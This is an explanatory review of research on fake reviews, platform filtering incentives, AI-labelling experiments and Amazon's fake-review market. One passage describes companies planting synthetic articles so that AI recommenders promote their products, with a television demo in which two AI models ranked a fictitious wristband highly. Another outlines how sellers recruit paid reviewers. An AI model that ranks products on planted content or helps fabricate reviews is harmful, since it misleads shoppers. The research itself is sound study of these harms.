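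Suppose a platform gives a large bonus to products that display 5.0 stars. Sellers whose honest rating would be 4.7 or 4.9 buy fake endorsements to reach 5.0, and as the bonus grows, nearly every seller displays that rating. A 5.0 then indicates little more than an average product. A 4.9 may even indicate a better one, because no seller pays to stop at 4.9, but hardly any products still display it. Buyers in the model fully understand this, but they still cannot tell which five-star sellers started at 4.9 and which at 3.

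Nguyen also proves that a higher rating is always a better sign than the one just below it if the platform pays no additional reward for it, so in this model cheap fakes alone cannot make a perfect score suspicious. The proofs assume that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating buy fakes at the same rate. If bad sellers bought more readily, buying would itself be evidence about the seller, and the comparison might not hold. A platform could test the main result by raising the bonus in some product categories but not others. Where the bonus rose, five-star ratings should become more common and predict returns and complaints less well. If they predicted them better, the model would be wrong about that market.

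### Why a platform might not want the best filter

Wang, Kumar and Liu (2020), in *On Platform's Incentive to Filter Fake Reviews*, model a platform that chooses how accurately to filter fake reviews. They find that it would not choose the most accurate filter even if accuracy cost nothing, because a more accurate filter can lower its payoff. The platform filters more accurately when it has a better reputation and when sellers compete less fiercely. Fierce competition can also lead a seller of good products to manipulate reviews more. They conclude that consumers and policymakers should not rely entirely on platforms to deal with fake reviews.

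An app store offers a simple way to follow how a platform's income can work against enforcement. In Dery, Hermel and Jelnov (2019), in *Cheating in Ranking Systems*, events unfold as follows:

1. A developer decides whether to cheat, for instance by buying ratings that lift an app to the top.
2. If the app reaches the top, a detector may send the store an alert. The detector misses some cheats and accuses some honest apps.
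3. The store either bans the app and earns nothing from it, or keeps it and collects the commission. If it keeps a cheat, it also loses some of its reputation.

Suppose the commission is worth $30,000 to the store and the lost reputation would cost it $20,000. The store then gains $10,000 by keeping a developer even when it is certain the developer is cheating, so it ignores the alerts. The developer expects this and cheats. A more accurate detector would not change either decision.

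If the store would lose more from a damaged reputation than it earns in commission, and the detector is good enough, the store bans some suspects and the developer cheats only some of the time. Cheating then becomes more common as the commission rises, as the detector misses more cheats, and as it wrongly flags more honest apps. False alarms have this effect because a developer whom the store may ban anyway has less reason to stay honest.

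A store that ignores alerts has no use for a better detector, but it does not profit from a worse one either. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, explain how a platform could. Good sellers in their model deliver what people buy, and bad sellers take the money and deliver nothing. The platform labels each seller as good or bad and collects a commission, c, on every sale. It labels a good seller correctly with probability α, and mislabels a bad seller as good with probability β. A buyer gains r from dealing with a good seller and loses 1 to a bad one. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more, and the share of good sellers settles at

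(1 − β) / [r(1 − α) + (1 − β)]

Mislabeling bad sellers lowers this share, so the platform loses some sales. But the bad sellers who remain sell more, and the platform collects its commission on those sales too. As long as the platform fails to recognize some good sellers, the gain exceeds the loss, and its revenue grows with β until β reaches α(r − c) / (1 − c). Beyond that, good sellers can no longer compete with bad ones, buyers stop trusting the labels, and sales collapse.

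Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin use r = 0.85 and c = 0.72 in one illustration. With those values and a platform that recognizes 90% of good sellers, the formulas imply that 91.5% of visits end in a purchase if the platform never mislabels a bad seller. If it mislabels 40% of bad sellers, just under the limit of 42%, the share rises to 91.9%. The platform's revenue is half a percent higher in the second case, but the average buyer's gain is 12% lower.

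A gain of half a percent is small, and a cautious company might not go so close to a collapse to get it. If the platform can recognize every good seller at no cost, perfect accuracy is among its most profitable choices, so it gains nothing from being less accurate. This result is milder than what Wang and colleagues found. When accuracy costs money, however, the most profitable policy can include paying to make bad sellers harder to recognize. A platform that can set its own commission may instead have an incentive to label sellers accurately, because a high commission leaves good sellers with thin margins, and they survive only if the labels are accurate. But in Dery and colleagues' model, developers cheat more when the commission rises, so a high commission does not guarantee a market free of cheating.

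Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin leave out, among other things, fakes that sellers buy, ratings that build up over time, repeat purchases and competition between platforms. Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising rather than commissions. Any of these models would describe a feed only if the company made money from the posts it ought to demote, perhaps because they hold viewers' attention or because the sellers behind them also buy advertisements.

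If a company obtained a better detector cheaply and used it at full strength everywhere, including on its most profitable sellers, that would be strong evidence against all three models. The speed of enforcement is weaker evidence, because a platform could be slow either because it profits from delay or because fakes are hard to detect. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* finds that the effect of manipulated reviews on sales turns negative as platforms filter them out, but that this can take as long as six months. Testing whether a platform profits from tolerating fakes requires estimates of how they affect its own revenue, which Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li's model of Amazon can supply.

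### Content written for AI recommenders

Sellers can also fabricate praise mainly for machines to read. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a model of this practice by Tony Ke, Liao Chenxi and Xu Xiaoyan. They use the term "synthetic content" for favorable articles, blog posts and forum answers that a company creates so that AI systems will recommend its product. In the model, a firm with a good product can usually rely on genuine praise, while a firm with a poor one has to manufacture it. The AI system counts both kinds of praise equally and recommends a product once it has enough favorable evidence. Consumers then check the product elsewhere. If they discover that the content was synthetic, they think less of the product, whatever its quality.

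Whether a ban would help consumers depends on how bad the low-quality products are. If they are terrible, synthetic content harms consumers, and a good firm that uses it risks looking terrible too. If they are only mediocre, synthetic content leads the AI system to recommend a wider range of products, including good ones that few people have written about yet, and a ban would make those harder to find.

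CUHK Business School distinguishes synthetic content from fake reviews, on the grounds that companies aim synthetic content at AI systems and need not mislead anyone with it. The distinction is weaker in one of its own examples, in which a company posts a question on Reddit and then recommends its own product from a second account. People read Reddit too, and they will take the answer for a stranger's honest advice. The argument against a ban seems to suit a company's accurate article about its own blender better than praise from an invented customer.

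The argument also assumes that consumers check the assistant's recommendations on other sites. It would be much weaker if shoppers usually bought whatever the assistant named, or if those sites carried the same planted text. The assumption that AI systems count fabricated evidence seems safer. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a demonstration on China Central Television in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked it highly.

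No buyer could have been pleased with that wristband, so it is one of the terrible products for which the model implies that synthetic content does harm. A single staged case cannot show how often companies plant content for products that bad. If audits of AI recommendations found that most planted content promotes such products, the model would support a ban.

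## Experiments with shoppers and viewers

The economic models assume that fake praise changes what people choose. Researchers can measure how much in experiments, because they know which product is best and decide at random who sees the fake praise.

### Fake reviews in a mock shop

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, recruited 10,000 adults in February 2020 to represent the UK population. Each participant picked a type of product (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then chose one of five models on pages that resembled Amazon's. Some randomly selected participants received the model they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to choose well. The five models had the same price but differed in quality. Which?, a British consumer group that tests products, had named one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", and rated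 the other three in between. The pages did not show these ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group saw genuine ratings and reviews that agreed with the tests. For the other five, the researchers raised the worst product's rating to 4.8 stars, and four of these groups also saw fake written reviews of it.

| What participants saw for the worst product | Chose the worst product | Chose the best product | Average loss per shopper |
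|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% | – |
| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% | £2.78 |
| Inflated stars and fake reviews | 23.1% | 23.1% | £7.16 |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake reviews | 21.5% | 24.0% | £6.18 |
| Inflated stars, fake reviews and a badge from the shop | 24.8% | 24.7% | £7.17 |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% | £4.15 |

Inflated stars and fake reviews together more than doubled the share of people who chose the worst product, making it as common a choice as the best one. Part of the stars' effect may have come from the product's position on the search page, which the shop sorted by rating.

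The clumsy reviews did almost as much damage as the others, although some of the reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them money and two praised a face cream. Participants in that group were slightly less likely to say they had read the reviews, so some may have missed the clues. The experiment predates the spread of AI-written reviews, but this result suggests that better writing would make each fake only a little more persuasive. AI may matter more for the number of fakes it lets sellers produce than for how well they are written.

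Experience with online shopping did not protect people either. Fakes had a larger effect on those who used Amazon more than once a month, who also spent about 30 seconds less on the task. People who said they did not trust Amazon reviews lost less, about $0.08 per dollar spent, compared with $0.13 for those who did.

Akesson and colleagues calculated these losses in four steps:

1. They showed 1,000 other British adults a table of the same products, including the test scores and verdicts from Which?, and asked for the most they would pay for each one.
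2. They gave these people a reason to answer truthfully. A computer drew a random price for one product. A lottery winner whose stated maximum was above that price bought the product at that price out of the prize money, and any other winner kept all the money. Anyone who overstated her maximum risked overpaying, and anyone who understated it risked missing a bargain.
3. They used the answers to predict how much each shopper in the main experiment would have paid, with the same information, for the product he or she had chosen.
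4. They compared the average of these values between groups.

The average person would have paid £25.78 for the best headphones and £6.49 for the worst, so a shopper misled by fakes into choosing the worst pair instead of the best lost £19.29. Across all products, choices were worth £58.85 on average in the group without fakes and £7.16 less in the group with false stars and fake reviews. That 12% loss appears to be the source of the estimate of about $0.12 per dollar spent, although £58.85 is what the products were worth to shoppers, not their price.

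The calculation relies heavily on the Which? verdicts. Half the people who valued the worst vacuum cleaner, listed at £150, would have paid £9 or less for it after seeing its verdict. Some of them might have been content with it if they had bought it and never read the test. The experiment did not survey buyers after a few months of use, which someone who wants to rank by results would prefer. The evidence that choices shifted is stronger than the estimate of what that shift was worth in pounds.

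The warning was a banner with advice on spotting fakes, including a reminder not to rely on stars alone. It reduced the share of people who chose the worst product from about 25% to 19%. Most of those it helped moved to a middling product, not the best one. Akesson and colleagues estimate that it cut the harm by about 44%, while the figures in the table give 42%. Both numbers are rough. Under one of the researchers' two methods for valuing choices, the 95% confidence interval for the warning's benefit runs from slightly below zero to about £6 per shopper.

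Participants who saw the banner were also four percentage points more likely to say they had chosen by brand. Choosing by brand is sensible for a shopper who has just learned that reviews may be fake, but it would hurt an honest new seller that has only its good reviews to attract buyers. Every participant who saw the banner also saw fake reviews, so the experiment cannot show how often the banner would steer people away from a good product with honest reviews.

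A mock shop leaves out other effects too. Participants could not leave without choosing a product, return one or gradually lose faith in reviews, so Gandhi and colleagues studied mistrust by surveying Amazon shoppers about how common they think fake reviews are. Sellers could not respond to the warning by writing milder fakes, as Knapp's model predicts they would. Because the researchers gave the fakes to the worst product, the experiment measures the harm when bad sellers cheat, but not which sellers cheat.

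### Alerts about businesses that cheat

A platform can also name the businesses it catches. Yelp, a review site for local businesses, puts an alert on a business's page for 90 days, whereas Amazon quietly removes fake reviews. In *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, Watson, Matherly and Kirmani showed 303 people a Yelp page for a café. Half of them, chosen at random, first saw an alert that someone had offered rewards for reviews of the café.

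| Measure | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to choose the café (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.26 |
| Expected trustworthiness of its reviews (1–5) | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Read at least one review | 78% | 65% |
| Rating of Yelp's integrity (1–7) | 4.48 | 5.17 |

The alert made people less willing to go to the café and raised their opinion of Yelp. The café's honest reviewers also lost some readers, even though Yelp issues these alerts after removing the reviews it suspects. Yelp's gain is less certain than the café's loss, because participants rated Yelp minutes after seeing the alert, on points such as whether its transparency was admirable, and the experiment did not test whether they would use the site more.

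Watson and colleagues also examined 4,963 businesses that received alerts between 2012 and 2023. The businesses' new ratings had climbed to about 0.3 stars above the expected level half a year before the alert, and fell back to that level as soon as the alert appeared. Yelp did not choose these businesses at random. Ratings may also have fallen because the fake reviews stopped arriving, rather than because customers punished the businesses.

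In a randomized experiment, 599 people read an article about either fake reviews or a craze for plush toys, then watched a two-minute breathing exercise and reviewed it. To the researchers' surprise, those who had read about fake reviews wrote roughly three words more, on top of an average of 38.

On Yelp itself, people who had posted a review while an alert was on the page later wrote reviews that were one word longer, compared with an average of 141 words. These reviews also received 0.22 more "useful" votes (adjusted for the review's age), an increase of about a third over the average of 0.65. But this comparison was not randomized, and reviewers who stay active may gain readers whether or not they have seen an alert. Length is also a poor measure of quality now that AI can lengthen any text.

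Watson and colleagues caution that Yelp makes most of its money from advertising and that a retailer might fare differently. If Amazon put an alert on a blender, a shopper might buy another blender there or leave for another shop, whereas a Yelp user can avoid a café without leaving Yelp.

### Recognizing AI-made people

Shoppers who see a synthetic testimonial may not need an alert if they can tell that the speaker is artificial. Which? (2026) tested this in March 2026 with 514 people, weighted to represent UK adults. Each participant watched three videos from a set of two real videos and two made with AI, and tried to identify which were real. One fake was an advertisement that appeared to come from the pharmacy chain Boots.

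Which? reported that 70% of participants misjudged at least one of three videos, compared with the 87.5% expected if everyone had guessed. The detailed results imply that participants judged about 64% of videos correctly, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but not good enough to rely on. Four videos are too few to show how well people do in general. A meta-analysis cited in *AI Deepfake MCs Are Fooling Millions on TikTok With Fake News* (Cole, 2026) put people's average accuracy at 55.54%.

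Participants in the test knew that some of the videos were fake and had been asked to look for them. People scrolling through a feed haven't been asked to look for fakes and probably do worse. A university team analyzed eight fake videos for Which? with several detection tools and found conclusive signs of AI in only three. Another expert judged three of the eight to be fake, all of which the university team had classified as real.

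### When people are told

If people cannot recognize synthetic endorsers, a platform can label them. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025), a study for the Canadian policy institute the Dais, tested labels in people's own Facebook feeds. Its 2,472 participants installed a browser extension that rebuilt the first 50 posts in their feed and added two AI-generated ones. The study randomly assigned participants to see the AI-generated posts with no label, with a small label, or behind a full-screen notice they had to click away.

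The full-screen notice lowered the share of people who remembered seeing the posts, from 46% to 39% for one and from 67% to 43% for the other. The small label had no significant effect on whether people saw either post. Among those who saw the posts, neither label changed how many believed them or would share them, so the full-screen notice in effect worked like a demotion, reducing only the posts' audience.

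Two other experiments found that labels informed people but changed little else. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about public policy. At random, the message carried a label saying that an AI model wrote it, a label saying that a human expert wrote it, or no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much the message changed people's views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), 911 people evaluated social media posts with one of ten label designs or none. The labels made them more likely to believe that AI had made the content, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. If the groups were equal, only about 80 people saw each design,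 so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Labels seem to matter more in advertising. New York University's Stern School of Business reports that telling consumers AI had made an advertisement cut the share of viewers who clicked on it by 31.5%. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* describes a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, in which disclosing that an influencer was AI reduced both clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video. In an experiment with 358 people, *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value* found that disclosure lowered people's intention to buy, partly because they found the advertisement less credible.

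One possible reason for the difference is that a reader can judge a policy argument without knowing who wrote it. A testimonial depends much more on the speaker, because her experience is the reason to believe her. If this is right, labels should reduce the effect of an invented customer's story more than that of an ordinary product picture. Researchers could test this by putting the same label on both. Another possible reason is that a field experiment with over a million people can detect changes in behavior too small to show up in a survey.

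People who know that an influencer is artificial may still react to her. According to Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, participants in one study knew that an influencer was AI-generated but still responded according to whether they liked her, trusted her or felt she understood them. In the experiment reported in *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI influencer recognition* (2026), both labels and a short lesson helped young adults recognize AI influencers, but recognizing them did not stop the young adults from comparing themselves with the influencers in ways associated with lower well-being. A viewer could therefore read a label on the weeping woman's post and still be moved by her.

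Labels can also affect posts that do not carry them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. People also became more skeptical of true claims with labelled images. If a platform labels only some synthetic testimonials, the unlabelled ones might likewise become more credible.

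Most of these experiments measured responses to labels that were still new. CX Network's *Virtual influencers being used for customer acquisition* reports that New York's law on synthetic performers took effect in June 2026, with EU transparency rules due in August. Viewers may stop noticing labels once they see them every day, or they may learn to avoid the accounts that carry them. An experiment that shows each person one label cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

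### When people are not told

When synthetic content is unlabeled and looks human-made, people often respond to it about as well as they do to human-made content. *AI in disguise* compares advertisements from more than 7,000 advertisers, which people saw over 16 billion times. Those with AI-generated images drew more clicks than those with human-made images, but only if the images did not look like AI. This was not a randomized experiment, because advertisers chose which images to use. In a later version of the study, which was commissioned by the advertising company Taboola according to AdNews' *Study*, 0.76% of views of AI advertisements led to a click, compared with 0.65% for human ones. Under the strictest statistical controls, the two performed about equally.

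These advertisements mostly test pictures, not endorsers. Results for synthetic presenters are less favorable. For *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared sales of 328 products before and after a fashion retailer on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site, introduced AI presenters to promote products in live video, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025). Human presenters sold more than the AI presenters, which sold barely more than having no presenter. This comparison was not randomized either, and the technology has improved since. UBC Sauder's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans …yet* (2025) adds that the AI presenters sold more when they looked, spoke and behaved more like real people.

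In the field experiment with 1.8 million consumers, virtual influencers also drew more engagement when they were more human-like. MediaCat's *Influencer study* reports an apparently opposite result: people randomly assigned to see a cartoon-like influencer responded about as favorably as those who saw a real person, while those who saw a realistic virtual influencer responded less favorably. But that experiment measured attitudes and purchase intentions, whereas the field experiment measured clicks and video plays. The results are consistent with people clicking on realistic influencers they say they dislike, but they do not prove it, because the two experiments also used different characters.

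### What a ranking system learns from these responses

If viewers do not know that the weeping woman is invented, their clicks cannot show whether they would mind. The results from advertising and live video suggest that a system trained on those clicks would favor the most human-looking synthetic endorsers.

Adding labels does not solve this if the system keeps ranking by clicks. Suppose two companies run the same advertisement with the same AI-generated customer, and only one labels it. If 1% of viewers click on the unlabelled version and the label reduces clicks by as much as NYU Stern reports, about 0.69% click on the labelled one. The system then ranks the honest company's advertisement lower because of its label, and both companies learn that disclosure loses them customers.

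Honest reviewers who use AI face the same problem. *Unspectacular Feed* also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was mandatory. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that even the label "AI-edited" lowered performance in the advertising study. A real buyer who discloses that AI corrected her grammar might therefore lose readers to a fake review with no disclosure.

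A defender of ranking by results can fairly object that clicks may have fallen because people dislike AI, not because they object to deception. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because their labels described how the content was made, not whether anyone had the experience it described. Researchers could show one group a testimonial labelled "a buyer wrote this with AI" and another group the same words labelled "this customer does not exist". An equal drop in clicks would suggest that people are reacting to AI itself, while a larger drop for the second label would suggest that they care whether the customer is real.

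Even that experiment would measure only a first reaction. To learn whether satisfied users object, researchers would have to show people an invented customer's recommendation of a good product, let them use the product for a few weeks, and then tell a random half of them that the customer was not real. They could then compare how many people in each half kept the product and how many wanted more recommendations of that kind.

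## Market data on fake reviews

Akesson and colleagues chose which product in their mock shop got the fake reviews, but in a real shop the sellers choose, and outsiders can rarely tell which reviews are fake. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) partly solves this problem with data from research assistants who were sent into the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers.

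### How sellers buy reviews

The groups had about 16,000 members each, and sellers posted more than 500 requests a day in the average group. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them. A purchase usually went like this:

1. A seller posted a photo of a product, without a link that Amazon could trace.
2. An interested member contacted the seller privately and searched Amazon for keywords that the seller supplied.
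3. She found the product, bought it and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos.
4. Once the review appeared, the seller refunded her through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 of these products by choosing requests more or less at random. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, prices, sales and search positions, along with the reviews of 2,714 competing products. They knew which sellers were recruiting reviewers, but not which individual reviews were fake.

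Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023), in *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, note that the recruited reviewers often don't test the product or even open the box. They also calculate how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of a fake review. If a $25 blender costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19, which covers the blender, sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission. The seller earns $8 on each later sale, so three extra sales pay for the review. If the blender costs $20 to make, the seller earns only $3 per sale and needs nine. If, as Gandhi and Hollenbeck assume, the blender that costs less to make is also the worse one, the worse product gains more from fake reviews. Repeat business could lead better sellers to buy more fake reviews, but this difference in profit per sale works in the opposite direction.

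AI would save these sellers little money. A language model can write the review, but someone still has to buy the product, and that purchase accounts for most of the cost.

### Effects on ratings and sales

Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon. The products averaged 4.4 stars, slightly more than their competitors, when He and colleagues first saw their sellers recruiting. Over the next two weeks, new ratings averaged about 0.11 stars higher than before, and the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Some of the extra buyers were the recruited reviewers, and many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising during this time, so the fake reviews may not have caused the whole increase.

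A change at Amazon helped the researchers separate these causes. In mid-March 2020, the company deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting at about that time, so they gained few or no reviews from it. The researchers compared these products with others whose sellers had recruited at other times. They used Amazon's sales rank, in which the best seller is number 1, so a falling number means rising sales. After recruiting began, the rank number rose by about 22% for the 74 products and fell by about 16% for the others. Prices, coupons and advertising changed by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that the reviews made the difference.

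The size of the effect is less certain, because 74 products is a small number and the purge coincided with the pandemic's disruption of demand for many goods in mid-March 2020. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected all products in a given week, but not for sudden demand for particular products, such as hair clippers. When they repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared both times, which makes a coincidence less likely.

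### How Amazon responded

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers were recruiting fake reviewers, compared with 23% for competing products. Some of the deleted reviews of competing products may have been fakes from sellers whom the researchers never saw recruiting, and others may have been genuine reviews that Amazon deleted by mistake.

Half of the deleted reviews stayed up for more than 53 days, and the average was over 100 days. But half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so most sellers had finished their campaigns, and had probably made sales from them, before Amazon deleted the reviews.

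About 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted came from verified purchases, as did 96% of those it kept. A purchase record shows that the reviewer ordered the product, but not whether the seller refunded her. Checking purchases would therefore exclude invented customers but miss nearly all of these fakes.

Amazon also doesn't seem to have demoted the products. Their positions in search results improved when sellers began recruiting reviewers and stayed better for at least two months after they stopped, even though sales fell and Amazon deleted many of the reviews. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could make buying fake reviews very unprofitable by lowering a product's search position when it deletes them. Sellers can replace deleted reviews by buying more, but if they drop to the fifth page of results, they lose the customers that the reviews were supposed to attract.

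### Which sellers buy fakes

Sherry He and colleagues found that after Amazon sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, their products' share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings fell below their level when recruiting began. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did worst. Two months after recruiting stopped, more than 20% of their new ratings were one-star. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fakes mostly help good new products find their first buyers. Dellarocas's model allows for good sellers buying fakes to get noticed, but their products should then keep earning high ratings after the buying stops.

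The 70% figure overstates the change in buyers' opinions. If 40% of a product's new reviews are five-star fakes, stopping the fakes raises the one-star share by two thirds even if honest buyers' opinions stay the same. The fall in ratings to below their starting level is better evidence that opinions changed. He and colleagues acknowledge that this fall might partly reflect buyers who rated an ordinary product harshly because they expected a 4.5-star one, although those buyers were also harmed.

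Gandhi and colleagues estimated the quality of the same products more directly, defining it as the probability that an honest reviewer has a five-star experience. They excluded five-star reviews from accounts that had praised several products whose sellers were suspected of buying fakes, then estimated each product's quality from its remaining reviews. Quality averaged 0.41 for products whose sellers bought fakes and 0.64 for the rest. Shoppers could not see this difference in the displayed ratings, which averaged 4.34 stars for products with fakes and 4.31 for their close competitors.

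In Yasui's model, sellers with better products buy more fake reviews than others with the same rating. Here the displayed ratings were nearly the same on average, and the sellers who bought fakes had worse products. This does not quite test the model, because the displayed ratings already included the fakes. The quality estimates also depend on which reviews the researchers excluded. They attributed 47% of the five-star reviews of the average product with fakes to suspect accounts, compared with 0.6% for honest products. If some of those reviewers were sincere, the products with fakes were better than 0.41 suggests, but the error would have to be large to close the gap.

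Even a platform that cares only about satisfied buyers would want to know about fake reviews. Suppose two blenders both display 4.3 stars, and the platform learns that one of the sellers has been recruiting reviewers. Based on the averages, it should expect 41 out of 100 honest reviewers to be delighted with that blender and 64 out of 100 with the other. Once the blenders have sold thousands of units, returns and complaints might reveal the difference anyway, and knowing about the fakes would add little. For a new blender, it could be the best evidence the platform has. The claim that authenticity adds nothing to measured satisfaction is therefore least plausible for new products.

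Evidence from restaurants supports a similar conclusion, but less directly. Luca and Zervas used the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. According to a 2020 draft by He and colleagues, Luca and Zervas found more of these reviews for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and those with more close competitors. Since a low rating can come from bad food or bad luck with early reviewers, the result fits both Yasui's model and the simpler view that bad restaurants cheat more. It also depends on Yelp's filter. If the software is more likely to flag praise for struggling independent restaurants, they will appear to cheat more even if they don't. Filters do differ between companies. Yelp was less likely to filter long reviews, while the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than those it kept.

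### Open rewards on Taobao

Sellers can also pay for reviews openly, and in the best-known case the sellers who did so were the better ones. *Buying reputation as a signal of quality* (Li, Tadelis and Zhou, 2020) studied a scheme that the Chinese shopping site Taobao introduced in March 2012. A seller could offer a small rebate for feedback on a product and deposit the money with Taobao. Software checked whether each comment was informative, for example by its length and whether it mentioned the product's main features. Taobao paid buyers the same rebate for informative comments whether they were positive or negative.

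| | Taobao rebate | Refund arranged on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer must write | An informative comment, good or bad | A five-star review |
| Usual payment | A coupon, or about 1.4 yuan in cash | The full price of the product |
| Who decides whether to pay | Taobao | The seller |
| Whether readers can see the payment | Yes | No |

The data in the 2016 working paper by Li and colleagues cover nearly seven million purchases of phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans from 12,857 sellers. Sellers were more likely to offer rebates in months when a larger share of their ratings was positive. A product's sales rose by about 29% when its seller began offering a rebate on it, or by 36% in the version published in 2020. That version also finds that sellers used rebates especially for good products that had little feedback so far.

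Buyers seem to have taken the rebate offer as a sign of quality and not just as a discount. Ratings without text became about 14% more common when a seller offered a rebate, even though such ratings did not qualify for it. The rebates also made comments longer but not more favorable, and the share of positive ratings fell very slightly.

Li and colleagues did not assign the rebates at random, so a seller might have introduced them while improving a product's page in other ways. Their measure of quality is also imprecise, because Taobao entered a positive rating for every buyer who left none. Still, the contrast with Amazon makes sense, because a bad seller who joins the Taobao scheme pays customers to describe bad products, which hurts its reputation, while a bad seller who buys reviews on Facebook pays only for praise.

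A rewarded Taobao comment can be an authentic endorsement, because readers can see the reward. A ranking system that demoted every paid review would lose these comments along with the Facebook ones. The scheme is probably easier to exploit now than in 2012, because a buyer can ask an AI model for a detailed comment that mentions the right features of a phone she has barely used.

### What shoppers believe about fakes

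Fake reviews also affect shoppers who suspect them, so Gandhi and colleagues measured shoppers' suspicions in July 2023. They showed 401 people ten Amazon product pages each and asked for the probability that each product's seller had bought fake reviews. A participant who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought them and 60 cents if it had not.

On average, participants estimated a 42% chance that a seller had bought fake reviews when it had, and 39% when it had not. Their general level of suspicion was reasonable, since about 32% of the pages they saw belonged to sellers who had bought fakes, but they could hardly tell the two kinds of seller apart. In a second survey of 100 people, reading the reviews did not help. Most chose to look at the review texts, and those who did gave average estimates of 35.2% for sellers who had bought fakes and 34.8% for those who had not.

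Participants were more suspicious of products with high ratings, especially when there were few reviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* points out that a high rating is a poor sign of manipulation, so this suspicion hurts good sellers. A large number of reviews is one of the best signs that a rating is credible, but participants paid little attention to it. The products with fake reviews had a median of 77 reviews, compared with 274 for their close competitors.

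The payment rule is flawed because it rewards exaggeration. A participant who believes the probability is 40% can expect 52 cents if she says so but 60 cents if she answers 0%. Many people evidently did not exploit this, since the median answer for sellers who had bought fakes was 40%. When the researchers asked, without payment, how many of 100 random Amazon products had sellers who bought fake reviews, the average answer was 31. The finding that people cannot pick out the fakes is more reliable than the estimate of how suspicious they are, which the study uses in its next step.

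### A model of shoppers and sellers

Gandhi and colleagues built a three-stage model to estimate what would happen on Amazon without fake reviews, because nobody can observe that market.

First, a shopper uses a product's ratings to estimate its quality, q. If the seller is honest, each review is positive with probability q. If a share θ of the reviews is fake, the probability rises to

θ + (1 − θ) × q

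Survey participants thought that fakes make up about 38% of the reviews for a seller who buys them. At that share, a product of quality 0.41, the average for sellers who bought fakes, gets positive reviews 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.41 = 63% of the time, while an honest product of average quality gets them 64% of the time. A shopper cannot tell the two apart, so she weighs both possibilities using the probabilities from the survey and lowers her estimate for both.

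Second, the model predicts what a shopper buys from her estimate of quality, the price, the product's age and its search position. The estimated effect of each factor comes from weekly Amazon data. A 1% increase in expected quality raised a product's sales by about 1.5%, and a 1% increase in price lowered them by about 1.9% on average.

Third, sellers adjust their prices, and the simulation moves on to the next week. A product that loses its fake reviews sells less, so it gets fewer honest reviews and drops in the search results, which reduces its later sales. According to the model, fake reviews had raised the ratings of the products that had them by an average of 0.7 stars.

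Gandhi and colleagues then added and removed the fake reviews and the suspicion separately. The table shows the results from the December 2024 draft, after sellers adjust their prices. Percentages are changes from the first row.

| Scenario | Units sold by sellers who buy fakes | Units sold by honest sellers | Shoppers' welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes, and shoppers trust ratings | – | – | – | $18.77 million |
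| Fakes, but shoppers trust ratings | +27.6% | −2.6% | −0.79% | $18.90 million |
| No fakes, but shoppers suspect them | −3.0% | −1.5% | +0.15% | $18.44 million |
| Fakes, and shoppers suspect them | +25.4% | −4.1% | −0.68% | $18.59 million |

The second row isolates the misinformation effect, the third isolates the mistrust effect, and the last describes Amazon as it was. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in the 2025 version, fake reviews led the sellers who bought them to sell 27.2% more units and honest sellers to sell 4.4% fewer. In the 2024 draft, fake reviews let the typical seller who bought them charge 23 cents more, while the typical honest seller cut its price by 6 cents to compete.

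### What fakes cost shoppers

Misinformation caused nearly all the harm to shoppers by leading them to buy worse products. The net loss was about 15 cents per shopper, according to the draft's results. The figure in its introduction is 24 cents, but the smaller figure matches the table.

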